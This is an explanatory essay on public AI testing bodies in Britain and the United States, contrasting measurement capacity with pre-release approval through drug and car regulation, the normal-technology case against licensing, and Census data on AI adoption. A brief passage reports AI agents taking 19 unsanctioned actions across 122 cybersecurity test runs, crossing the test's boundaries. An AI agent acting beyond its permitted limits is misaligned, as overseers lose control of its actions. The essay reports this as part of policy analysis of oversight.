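# Government testing and monitoring of AI without pre-approval of releases

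## What it means to measure AI without approving its release

Since 2023, some governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Britain founded the first, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. The British body and its American counterpart test some models before release, but neither has the power to stop a company from releasing one.

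People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy agree that governments should be able to do this kind of testing. The halt camp wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, at least until someone can show how to keep it under human control. It needs public testers who can tell when a system is approaching dangerous levels of capability. The race camp wants the United States to build the most powerful systems before China does, and regards most regulation as a handicap. It also wants testers, to compare American models with Chinese ones and check the Chinese models for hidden dangers. The Trump administration kept the testing work when it reorganised the American centre in 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from an American advocacy group, attributes this to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry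 groups and the public. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Four other groups reject government approval of releases but still want the state to understand AI well. "AI as Normal Technology", a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. Scholars of technology diffusion study how fast inventions reach ordinary firms and workers. Defensive accelerationists want to speed up the technologies that protect people, and open-source advocates want developers to remain free to publish their models. It is unclear whether all these people endorse the same measure, because "evaluate AI" can mean that a government learns about a model or that it decides whether the model may be released.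 Someone can consistently support the first and oppose the second.

### Measurement capacity and the deployment gate

Measurement capacity is the staff, methods, access and legal means a government has for finding out what AI systems can do, how people use them and what harm they cause. Its three instruments are capability evaluations, incident reporting and adoption monitoring. All three appear, at least as possibilities, in the British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023).

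A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing firm Scale AI developed with the American centre. The questions concern procedures that could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps them unpublished so that developers cannot train their models on them. Scale tested about 30 models. According to Scale's account, reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were right about half the time and the best about two thirds of the time, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. No rule turns such a score into a decision, and Scale's head of policy said that the government has to do the analysis and make the policy choices.

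Such tests are harder to build for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person prompting each step. Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when the task is booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the flight was booked will miss a serious mistake the agent made in an earlier step.

Incident reporting covers events in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits, and near misses that could foreseeably have ended that way. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across 122 runs in four days of cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The institute found no resulting harm in the outside world, but these count as incidents because the agents crossed the test's boundaries.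 The institute knew of them because it was running the test. When the same thing happens inside a company, the government learns of it only if someone reports it. In October 2026, British ministers were still considering how to get serious incidents and near misses reported, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Adoption monitoring means regular statistics on who uses AI, for what, and with what effect on output and jobs. Of the three instruments, it is the least developed in the testing bodies' plans. The British founding paper mentions collating data on "deployment and usage". The American centre's task list covers only the adoption of foreign systems, which is more relevant to competition with China than to jobs. The instruments are also linked, since the British department expected evaluations of harms to society to draw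 partly on usage data and incident reports gathered after release.

A deployment gate is a rule or practice that bars a company from releasing a model until a public authority allows it. It is also called pre-approval or licensing. A gate can exist without a statute if companies in fact wait for official permission. Even blunt advice is not a gate. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told developers in October 2026 that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but the decision remained with them.

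### A new drug and a new car

An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. According to FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*, this has been the rule since 1938. The company tests the drug first in the laboratory and on animals, then on people, and usually has to submit two well-designed clinical trials. FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the results and decide whether the benefits outweigh the known risks. They also judge the label and the manufacturing controls. The agency allows ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. FDA's *Development & Approval Process* states that the reviewing centre does not test drugs itself. To measure drugs, the agency relies mainly on staff who can evaluate the evidence and a law that requires companies to produce it.

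For cars, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets them. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) states that American law does not require type approval, which is an official sign-off on a model before sale. The agency also runs two testing programmes of its own. One, described in NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, checks vehicles at random against the binding standards. The other gives cars star ratings to inform buyers. For these ratings, NHTSA drives cars into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour, measures the forces on the dummies and publishes the reports. In the frontal test, five stars mean a chance of serious injury below 10%, and one star means a chance above 40%. The models on the 2024 test list made up about 86% of the new fleet, according to an agency release reposted by Contract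 Laboratory (2024). A poor rating does not by itself take a car off the market, because the ratings go "beyond what is required by Federal law", in the words of NHTSA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement*.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in a vehicle has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and must then tell owners and fix the defect, usually without charge. If the manufacturer does not act, NHTSA can determine that the defect exists and order a recall. Larger manufacturers also submit quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so that NHTSA may spot a pattern before the company reports a defect.

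A government agency can test products extensively without approving their release, as NHTSA does with cars, or require approval while doing almost no testing itself, as the FDA does with new drugs. The car system still depends on compulsory standards, compulsory reporting and a power of recall, so using it as the model for AI without licences would require considerably more law than the British or American AI testing body has behind it. Recalls work for cars because the manufacturer can find the owners and make repairs. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can likewise withdraw or alter it, but when a developer publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone may hold a copy and nobody can call the copies back.

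### The two testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper states that it is "not a regulator", that it will not certify any system as safe and that it bears no responsibility for release decisions. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and that its work did not centre on bias or free speech. The founding paper, however, listed effects on society, including biased outputs, among four priorities for evaluation. In July 2026 the government moved responsibility for the institute to the centre of government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery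 of Government changes* (2026). The institute's legal position has stayed the same. It has no power to compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as dependent on the goodwill of the developers. That goodwill may not be enough if a foreign government intervenes. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October, Narayan had announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

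The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) announced, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The description of its work changed little with the second renaming, apart from replacing "AI" with "SI". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, assesses foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. Oddly, given these other tasks, it must also guard against "burdensome and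 unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce had already given CAISI that duty, along with the task of ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. None of these tasks gives the centre the power to demand a model or block one, and Executive Order 14409 of 2026 also disclaimed licensing. The centre is also weaker than its task list suggests. It has a small budget and no permanent head, and as of November 2026 it had not published any research recently.

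### Six questions to ask of any proposal

Readers can tell which kind of measure a proposal contains by asking six questions, since words such as "testing", "oversight" and "evaluation" do not show it. The answers for the two familiar regimes and the two testing bodies are below.

| | New drugs (US) | New cars (US) | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the authority measure? | Benefit, risk, labelling, manufacture | Compliance, crash protection, defects | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models |
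| At what stage? | Before sale, with some trials after | After the maker certifies, and in use | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| How does it get access? | The company must submit its data | It tests cars itself; makers must report | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements; published weights |
| Who sees the result? | The FDA and the company; the public through the label | The public | Government and developer; the public in part | Government and developer; the public when the centre publishes |
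| Who may act on it? | The FDA | Buyers, the maker, NHTSA | The developer; ministers within existing law | The developer; other agencies within existing law |
| What follows from a bad result? | No sale, or later loss of approval | A low rating, or a recall | Nothing the institute can order | Nothing the centre can order |

Proposals for reform in Britain differ in which powers they would add to testing. A petition, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, asks for legal authority for the institute to evaluate models before release and block those that pose a threat, so the body that tests models would also control their release. The campaign group ControlAI would make the institute an independent regulator that enforces safety standards. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the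 Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is more useful here because it identifies ten separate gaps in British law. Three of these are missing powers to obtain models, the absence of compulsory incident reporting, and the lack of a power to halt deployment. The committee wants all ten closed, but a government could compel access to models and require incident reports without taking the power to halt a release. It would then have something close to the car regime, with far more measurement capacity than either country has now.

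Some proposals could amount to either measurement or pre-approval, depending on their timing. In August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but, eWeek reported, did not rule out writing pre-release tests into law. Such a law might require a company to hand over its model but let it release whenever it likes, which would only add to measurement capacity. If the company also had to wait for the testers to finish, the law would create a gate, because the testers could hold a model back by being slow even without the power to refuse it. A company that could release after thirty days, whatever the testers found, would face a delay but would not need anyone's permission.

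## The normal-technology case for evidence and resilience over licences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and accept that AI may change the world as much as those did. But they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may slip out of human control. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan nonetheless called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them.

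They therefore want governments to know far more about AI, partly by requiring companies to disclose information, but they oppose licences. Their argument starts with a doubt about risk estimates, then appeals to a principle about liberty, and ends with a claim about where AI does its harm.

### Probabilities, liberty and SB 1047

Governments get conflicting advice on whether AI could become uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the experts to come to agree, and they do not think a government can compromise between the two views. Keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but if AI is normal technology, the same policy mainly concentrates the market. Encouraging open-weight models helps if AI is normal technology, but could be disastrous if AI could become uncontrollable.

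Narayanan and Kapoor object to choosing AI policy by expected value, where a government multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the policy with the best total. They argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a long record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from an exact model of the game. AI catastrophe has neither a record nor a model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.01%, catastrophe counts a thousand times more in the first calculation than in the second, and the two can lead to opposite policies. It is also impossible to reliably count the benefits a society loses by restricting AI, and some restrictions might make catastrophe more likely.

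They conclude that policy should be robust, meaning that it should help, or at least do no harm, even if its main assumptions turn out to be false. They add a principle from liberal political philosophy, that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government can act on a contested belief without forbidding anything, for example by paying for better defences against AI misuse. But if it requires a licence to develop certain models, it restricts people because of that belief, and so it owes them a justification they could accept.

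Their example is the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill vetoed in 2024. By their account, people sceptical of catastrophic risk came together as a camp that year, especially during the debate over the bill. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress, and in the authors' experience many of these thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority by acting on grounds that could persuade only people who already shared the bill's unstated premises. This account comes from one side of the dispute. It describes SB 1047 as safety regulation, not as a licensing scheme, so the complaint about legitimacy applies to more than pre-release approval.

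The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both the argument from probability and the principle. It thinks AI will probably start to improve itself within about ten years, with radical results. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) also disputes a distinction on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters can hardly estimate the risk of nuclear war any better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of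 dying in one. The group also recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators thought the danger of a Covid pandemic depended too much on unproven assumptions to act on.

This objection seems right about the distinction, but it weakens the policy less. Narayanan and Kapoor advise measures that would help whether or not the risk is zero, and they could give the same advice without the word "speculative". Their liberty principle is what rules out licences, and the AI Futures Project has a stronger objection to that. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will entrench bias and discrimination, and the group asks whether action against that would meet their own standard, since reasonable people dispute it too. The principle cannot forbid every rule that rests on a disputed belief, because the transparency requirements that Narayanan and Kapoor support also limit what companies may do. Presumably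 it means that more restrictive rules need wider agreement. If so, much depends on how restrictive a particular licence is, and a short compulsory review for a handful of companies is much less restrictive than a ban on open weights.

### Defences at the point of attack

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context outside the model, and that the main defences therefore belong downstream of it. In a phishing attack on a large company, for example, an attacker may use AI to scan social media for personal details, pick an employee, write a convincing email and exploit the account once the employee has given away a password. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. Nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. The main defences against phishing are email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems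 and trained staff, while those against biological weapons are checks on who obtains dangerous materials and equipment.

A licence acts much earlier, before anyone has built a harmful use around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a scheme from a UC Davis Law Review article by Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguished four ways of governing a new technology. The first two, risk analysis and precaution, work before harm occurs, while liability and resilience work mainly after it. All four writers think the first two suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment. Liability suits it better, though the cause of a harm is often uncertain and the threat of lawsuits may discourage development.

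That leaves resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Much of this work comes before any harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to prepare for shocks that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a company's model or a sudden jump in attackers' capabilities. They sort the possible measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Whose support they hope for |
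|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | Free press, equitable labour markets | All camps |
| Prerequisites for good defences and policy | Technical expertise in government, research on risks, transparency requirements, international cooperation | All camps |
| Measures that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, adverse-event reporting requirements, protection for researchers and whistleblowers | All camps |
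| Measures that help if AI is normal | Competition, open model releases, several regulators in place of one | Those who accept the premise |

Government expertise is therefore a prerequisite for carrying out the rest of this programme competently. Adverse-event reporting, a form of incident reporting, is among the measures that should help in any future. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with widely different beliefs about AI can accept both. They also recommend the measures in the last row, but cautiously, because these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to stay ready to change course.

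Several of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor expect everyone to accept are compulsory for companies, including transparency requirements and possibly reporting requirements. They therefore want the capacity to measure AI to include legal powers, but they do not want companies to need approval before deployment.

### What they want governments to find out

Because so much of the disagreement about AI comes from a lack of evidence, they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and list four ways to pursue it.

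- **Funding research on risks.** They want more work on questions downstream of the models, for example how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, on which they find a striking lack of knowledge. The existing AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains the failures that journalists happened to find newsworthy.
- **Monitoring use, risks and failures.** Research grants can pay for part of this. The rest may require regulation, in the form of what they call "evidence-seeking policies".
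- **Telling researchers what evidence is useful.** Policymakers have already done this for open-weight models by endorsing the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do with existing tools and information. Researchers then know which comparison to make.
- **Counting evidence as a cost or benefit of every policy.** Open-weight models let more people study AI risks, which is a reason to favour them. Proprietary models may make it easier to monitor how people use AI, which is a reason on the other side.

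Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they propose more funding for normal-technology questions as a healthy compromise. The AI Futures Project replies that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences. If that is right, the compromise would give more money to the side that already has most of the researchers. The gap Narayanan and Kapoor point to may still be real, though, because papers on fairness don't examine how attackers use AI.

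Capability evaluation has a smaller place on this list than a reader might expect. *AI as Normal Technology* questions the value of tests that resemble exams. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the paper argues that this reveals remarkably little about whether it could practise law. In a slide talk with the same title, Narayanan treats benchmarks as a measure of progress in methods and uses surveys and economic indicators to track what happens in society. The 2025 paper does not object in principle to early testing, however, and it includes audits, some of them before deployment, among the ways people can keep control of AI systems and anticipate catastrophic failures.

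### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor treat licences as a form of nonproliferation, a policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models are other forms. Most of their arguments against licences are therefore arguments against nonproliferation in general.

They think nonproliferation is very hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. A state can afford a training run that is too expensive for most companies, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and monitoring the data centres where training happens becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. To keep its restrictions effective, a government would have to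 make them steadily more severe.

They also think nonproliferation is brittle, because a society that depends on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands is badly exposed if one leaks. Narayanan adds in his slides that shocks come more suddenly under nonproliferation, presumably because people have had no chance to adapt to weaker versions of the same capability. Finally, nonproliferation concentrates power. With fewer developers, more products rely on the same few models, and one flaw can expose all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside those few companies would have the access that safety research needs. By 2026 the worry extended to governments. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the public clash over military use of Anthropic's Claude models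 raised concerns that officials could use model review and export controls to discipline companies they regard as noncompliant.

The argument from concentration is strong against a rule that allows only a few companies to build powerful models. It is weaker against a review that any developer can pass, unless the review is so expensive that small developers give up. The AI Futures Project objects that hardly anyone proposes to ban open-source AI while leaving the large companies alone, and that most real proposals either restrict those companies or are treaties between states. It also doubts that wide distribution helps a government respond in a crisis. It suggests, by analogy, that a state that suddenly had to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

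The banking example illustrates control well, but resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense also covers what happens when control fails. A sanctions regime does not show how well a hospital copes with an attack that has got through. Their argument that restrictions make a society brittle holds only if the society neglects its other defences, and a government can restrict models and harden hospitals at the same time. They claim that nonproliferation draws attention away from other defences, but the 2025 paper offers little evidence that governments behave this way.

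### What counts as extraordinary

"Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", a May 2026 essay by the same two authors, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates two arguments that many readers had conflated. The authors predict slow economic change because new tools spread slowly through organisations. Their view of misuse does not rest on slow adoption, because a criminal can attack a hospital with a new AI tool at once, even though the hospital may take years to put the same tool into use. The danger from misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well a society has prepared.

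This means that a fast rise in AI-assisted attacks would not refute the economic forecast, but also that the forecast is no reassurance about attacks. The case against licences therefore has to rest on the claim that resilience works. Their main evidence comes from software security. For years, programs such as fuzzers, which bombard software with inputs until something breaks, have found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Attackers could get these tools freely, but so could defenders, who also had better access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of defence. The authors acknowledge that such transitions were painful. Fifteen-year-olds could once take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk. A company with a security team can run a fuzzer on its code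 every night, but it is less clear who does that for a rural hospital, which is why they call for public investment in such places.

They then define an "extraordinary" intervention by three marks that could apply to any powerful technology. Such an intervention is precautionary, meaning it restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate but have not yet seen. It places the burden on actors who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the company that makes a tool rather than the criminal who misuses it. And it bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral action. An intervention need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

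They place voluntary evaluations before release "relatively low" on this scale. They were referring to an executive order, then only rumoured, under which companies would commit to such tests. Done well, they write, the tests could tilt the balance towards defenders by giving them more time to prepare for new capabilities. They also call export controls on chips a modest intervention, but doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

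The normal-technology position is against compulsory approval but compatible with early testing. Two intermediate cases are harder to classify. A licence enacted by a legislature after full debate would still be precautionary and burden the toolmaker, but it would not bypass democratic procedure, so by their own standard it is less extraordinary than a licence by decree. A law requiring companies to submit models for testing, without letting the government block release, would resemble the disclosure duties they already support. The essay does not discuss such a law, though it seems to fit their view better than a licence would.

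Narayanan and Kapoor worry that modest restrictions will lead to broader ones. They argue that if governments try to hold capabilities back permanently, they will have to restrict open-weight models, then access to companies' own services, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask anyone who favours extraordinary action to say where it would stop. They cite the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and rumours of licensing as signs of movement in this direction. Five months later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system in the United States.

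Proponents of the normal-technology view cite a mixed historical record. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only those who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. But proponents acknowledge that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance, and that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no such physical bottleneck.

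### Thompson's objection and a critic who keeps the policies

The essay was a reply to Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the original paper one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI he had seen, and agreed that growth and employment so far looked normal, but asked what would follow if the paper was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his objection as being that every general-purpose technology brings new risks, but AI is abnormal because even its developers don't foresee its dangers. That would justify extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products the government considers too dangerous.

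In reply, they point out that Thompson leaves the interventions vague, set out what serious enforcement would require, and argue that resilience protects people regardless of where or when a risk appears. They barely address the point about emergence, which is a problem for both licensing and resilience. If developers cannot foresee what a model will be able to do, a licensing office with a fixed list of tests cannot foresee it either. Putting the burden of proof on the company, as the FDA does with drugs, would not solve this, because no company can prove the absence of dangers that nobody has thought of. A strict office would therefore approve almost nothing, and a lenient one would miss the dangers Thompson fears. Resilience has a similar weakness. A laboratory supplier can screen orders for known pathogens, but it has no comparable defence against a threat that no one has identified.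 Thompson's premise most directly supports continued observation, before and after release, by people with the skill to recognise something new.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, goes much further than Thompson in rejecting the premise but says the policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while adversaries improve their means of attack. It says the ideas about resilience and decentralisation "can survive" even if the rest of the paper it criticises fails. It describes biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. That risk does not depend on a rogue AI, only on models that make it easier to design and produce a pathogen, and according to the response, existing models already give meaningful help.

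The May 2026 essay contains a reply to this worry, though it was not addressed to this critic. A biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and governments can act on each of these now. They can screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous materials. They can also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps in those controls. This last measure is effectively a capability evaluation. It differs from a licensing test because the results go to people who can close the gaps, not to an office that decides on release. The reply is less convincing for hostile states, which may already own the laboratories and which the critic expects to have such models anyway. However, an American licence would not stop a foreign state from training its own model either.

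*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for Asterisk in November 2025 with the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, is a fuller response to opponents who share the policies but not the premise. The writers agree that companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate advanced systems during and at the end of training, and that governments should build the expertise to follow AI and can play a role in evaluating models, especially for national security. None of the eleven points of agreement gives a government a say over releases. The AI Futures Project had already called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and the hope that people with opposed forecasts could accept the same measures has come true at least among these six writers.

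The joint text also states when Narayanan and Kapoor would give up their framework. The normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if, within the next decade, someone develops and deploys an AI that can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply. This condition makes their advice that governments stay ready to change course somewhat more specific. A government could follow that advice only if it could see such a system coming, which is another reason for measurement, whether or not their forecast is right.

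### Whether a weak state can manage it

Resilience may require more of a government than licensing does, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. Licensing needs one authority to supervise a limited number of companies. Resilience needs a legislature that passes laws and provides money, agencies that cooperate, early warning systems, and someone to get information quickly to hospitals, schools and power companies. They write that decades of added veto points and procedure have weakened the American state, and that the federal government is not known for being good at these tasks. Unilateral action is tempting by comparison because it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find morally satisfying, and because a president can act without Congress, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act. Narayanan and Kapoor understand the attraction, and say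 only that they "lean towards" repairing the normal process.

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because running a licensing system is harder than announcing one. The FDA can refuse a drug with some authority because its staff can judge the evidence. A licensing office built on the small American AI testing centre would probably either approve models with little scrutiny or delay them while it tried to understand them. Partial resilience also tends to be more useful than partial licensing. Securing half the country's hospitals makes those hospitals safer, whereas an attacker can get around a licence that covers half the world's capable developers by using a model from the other half.

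The lack of progress on measures that both camps say they want is more troubling for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. By May 2026, they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research. The sign of progress they could name on cyber risks was a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination. These measures are among the least demanding in the programme, and defending thousands of hospitals and schools would take far more. A supporter of licences can fairly ask what protects people in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run", but that the extra months are worth little unless someone uses them to repair the systems under threat.

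## Diffusion writers and the monitoring of AI adoption

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects AI to change the economy slowly, but he asks which countries will benefit most. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country gains a lasting economic advantage from a major technology more by spreading it through the whole economy than by inventing it first. A government that accepts this needs to know how many firms use AI and how they benefit from it, which no test of a model can show.

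### Ding's case for watching adoption

Ding's argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which nearly every part of the economy can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he said that technologies have an impact only once they reach their potential users. Britain led in steam power but lost its dominance to the United States and Germany, and the United States later outpaced Japan by spreading computers more effectively. Ding thinks such outcomes depend heavily on how many people have ordinary engineering skills. For AI, he has in mind a developer who can adapt an open-source model to an industry's data and show a company how to use it in its work.

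In 2023 he applied the idea to China in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. One measures innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, and includes the quality of a country's top three universities. The other measures diffusion capacity, the ability to spread breakthroughs, and includes links between businesses and universities. China's average world rank was 13.8 on the innovation indicators, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 on the diffusion indicators, where the United States averaged 26.9.

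Ding decided which indicators belonged in which group, and a different grouping might narrow the gap. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample for predicting a fourth. But he cites a separate study in which research spending and patents tracked later productivity less well than indicators of how widely information about new products had spread. If that holds for AI, two countries with equally good models could grow at very different rates, and nobody could predict the difference from the models' test scores.

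Ding limited his claim to economic competition. He told the senators that measures of innovation may deserve priority where military power or control of supply chains is at stake, so his thesis is not an argument against testing models for dangerous capabilities. He also said that fear of China was a poor reason to reject sensible guardrails on AI. His main proposal for measurement was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which assessed new technologies from 1972 to 1995.

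### What the Census figures measure

The main American source on firms' use of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. From September 2023 to October 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau changed this to use in "any of its business functions". The results look like this:

| Date | What the survey asked about | Share of firms using AI |
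|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Start of 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17–18% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | About 22% |

The first figure comes from Employ America, a research group, and the next two from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) gives 18% for the months around the change of wording. The last figure comes from *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article.

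The rise from 3.7% to 10% reflects growth in AI use, because the survey question stayed the same. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculates that the rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The jump from 10% to 17% is almost entirely due to a change in the question's wording, which let firms count AI use in marketing, accounting and administration. The jump happened within a few weeks, too short a time for so many firms to have adopted AI. The rise from 18% to 22% again reflects growth.

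Adoption rose by a factor of 2.7 under the old wording of the question and 1.2 under the new. Multiplying the two gives an estimated rise of a little more than threefold in under three years. This is a better estimate than the sixfold rise found by comparing only the first and last figures, which come from different questions. The threefold estimate assumes that use in any function had been growing at the same pace as use in production, which nobody can check for the years before the bureau asked about it.

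The growth of AI adoption is easier to establish than its level. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the American survey with a European one in which firms see a list of eight AI technologies and report whether they use any of them for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. About 7% of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, so the European ratio implies that 34% used it for some purpose. The American survey's new question about any use found only half that. The bank's economists suspect that a single general question still misses many uses that a list would bring to mind.

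Estimates of adoption also depend on whether a survey counts firms or people. Weighting firms by number of employees raises Bonney and colleagues' figure from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Surveys of workers find that roughly 40% use it on the job. The St. Louis Fed's economists now consider the gap between these worker surveys and the old Census figures mostly an illusion, but several early papers took it as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms. A government that based its training programmes on those papers would have planned for less AI use than there was.

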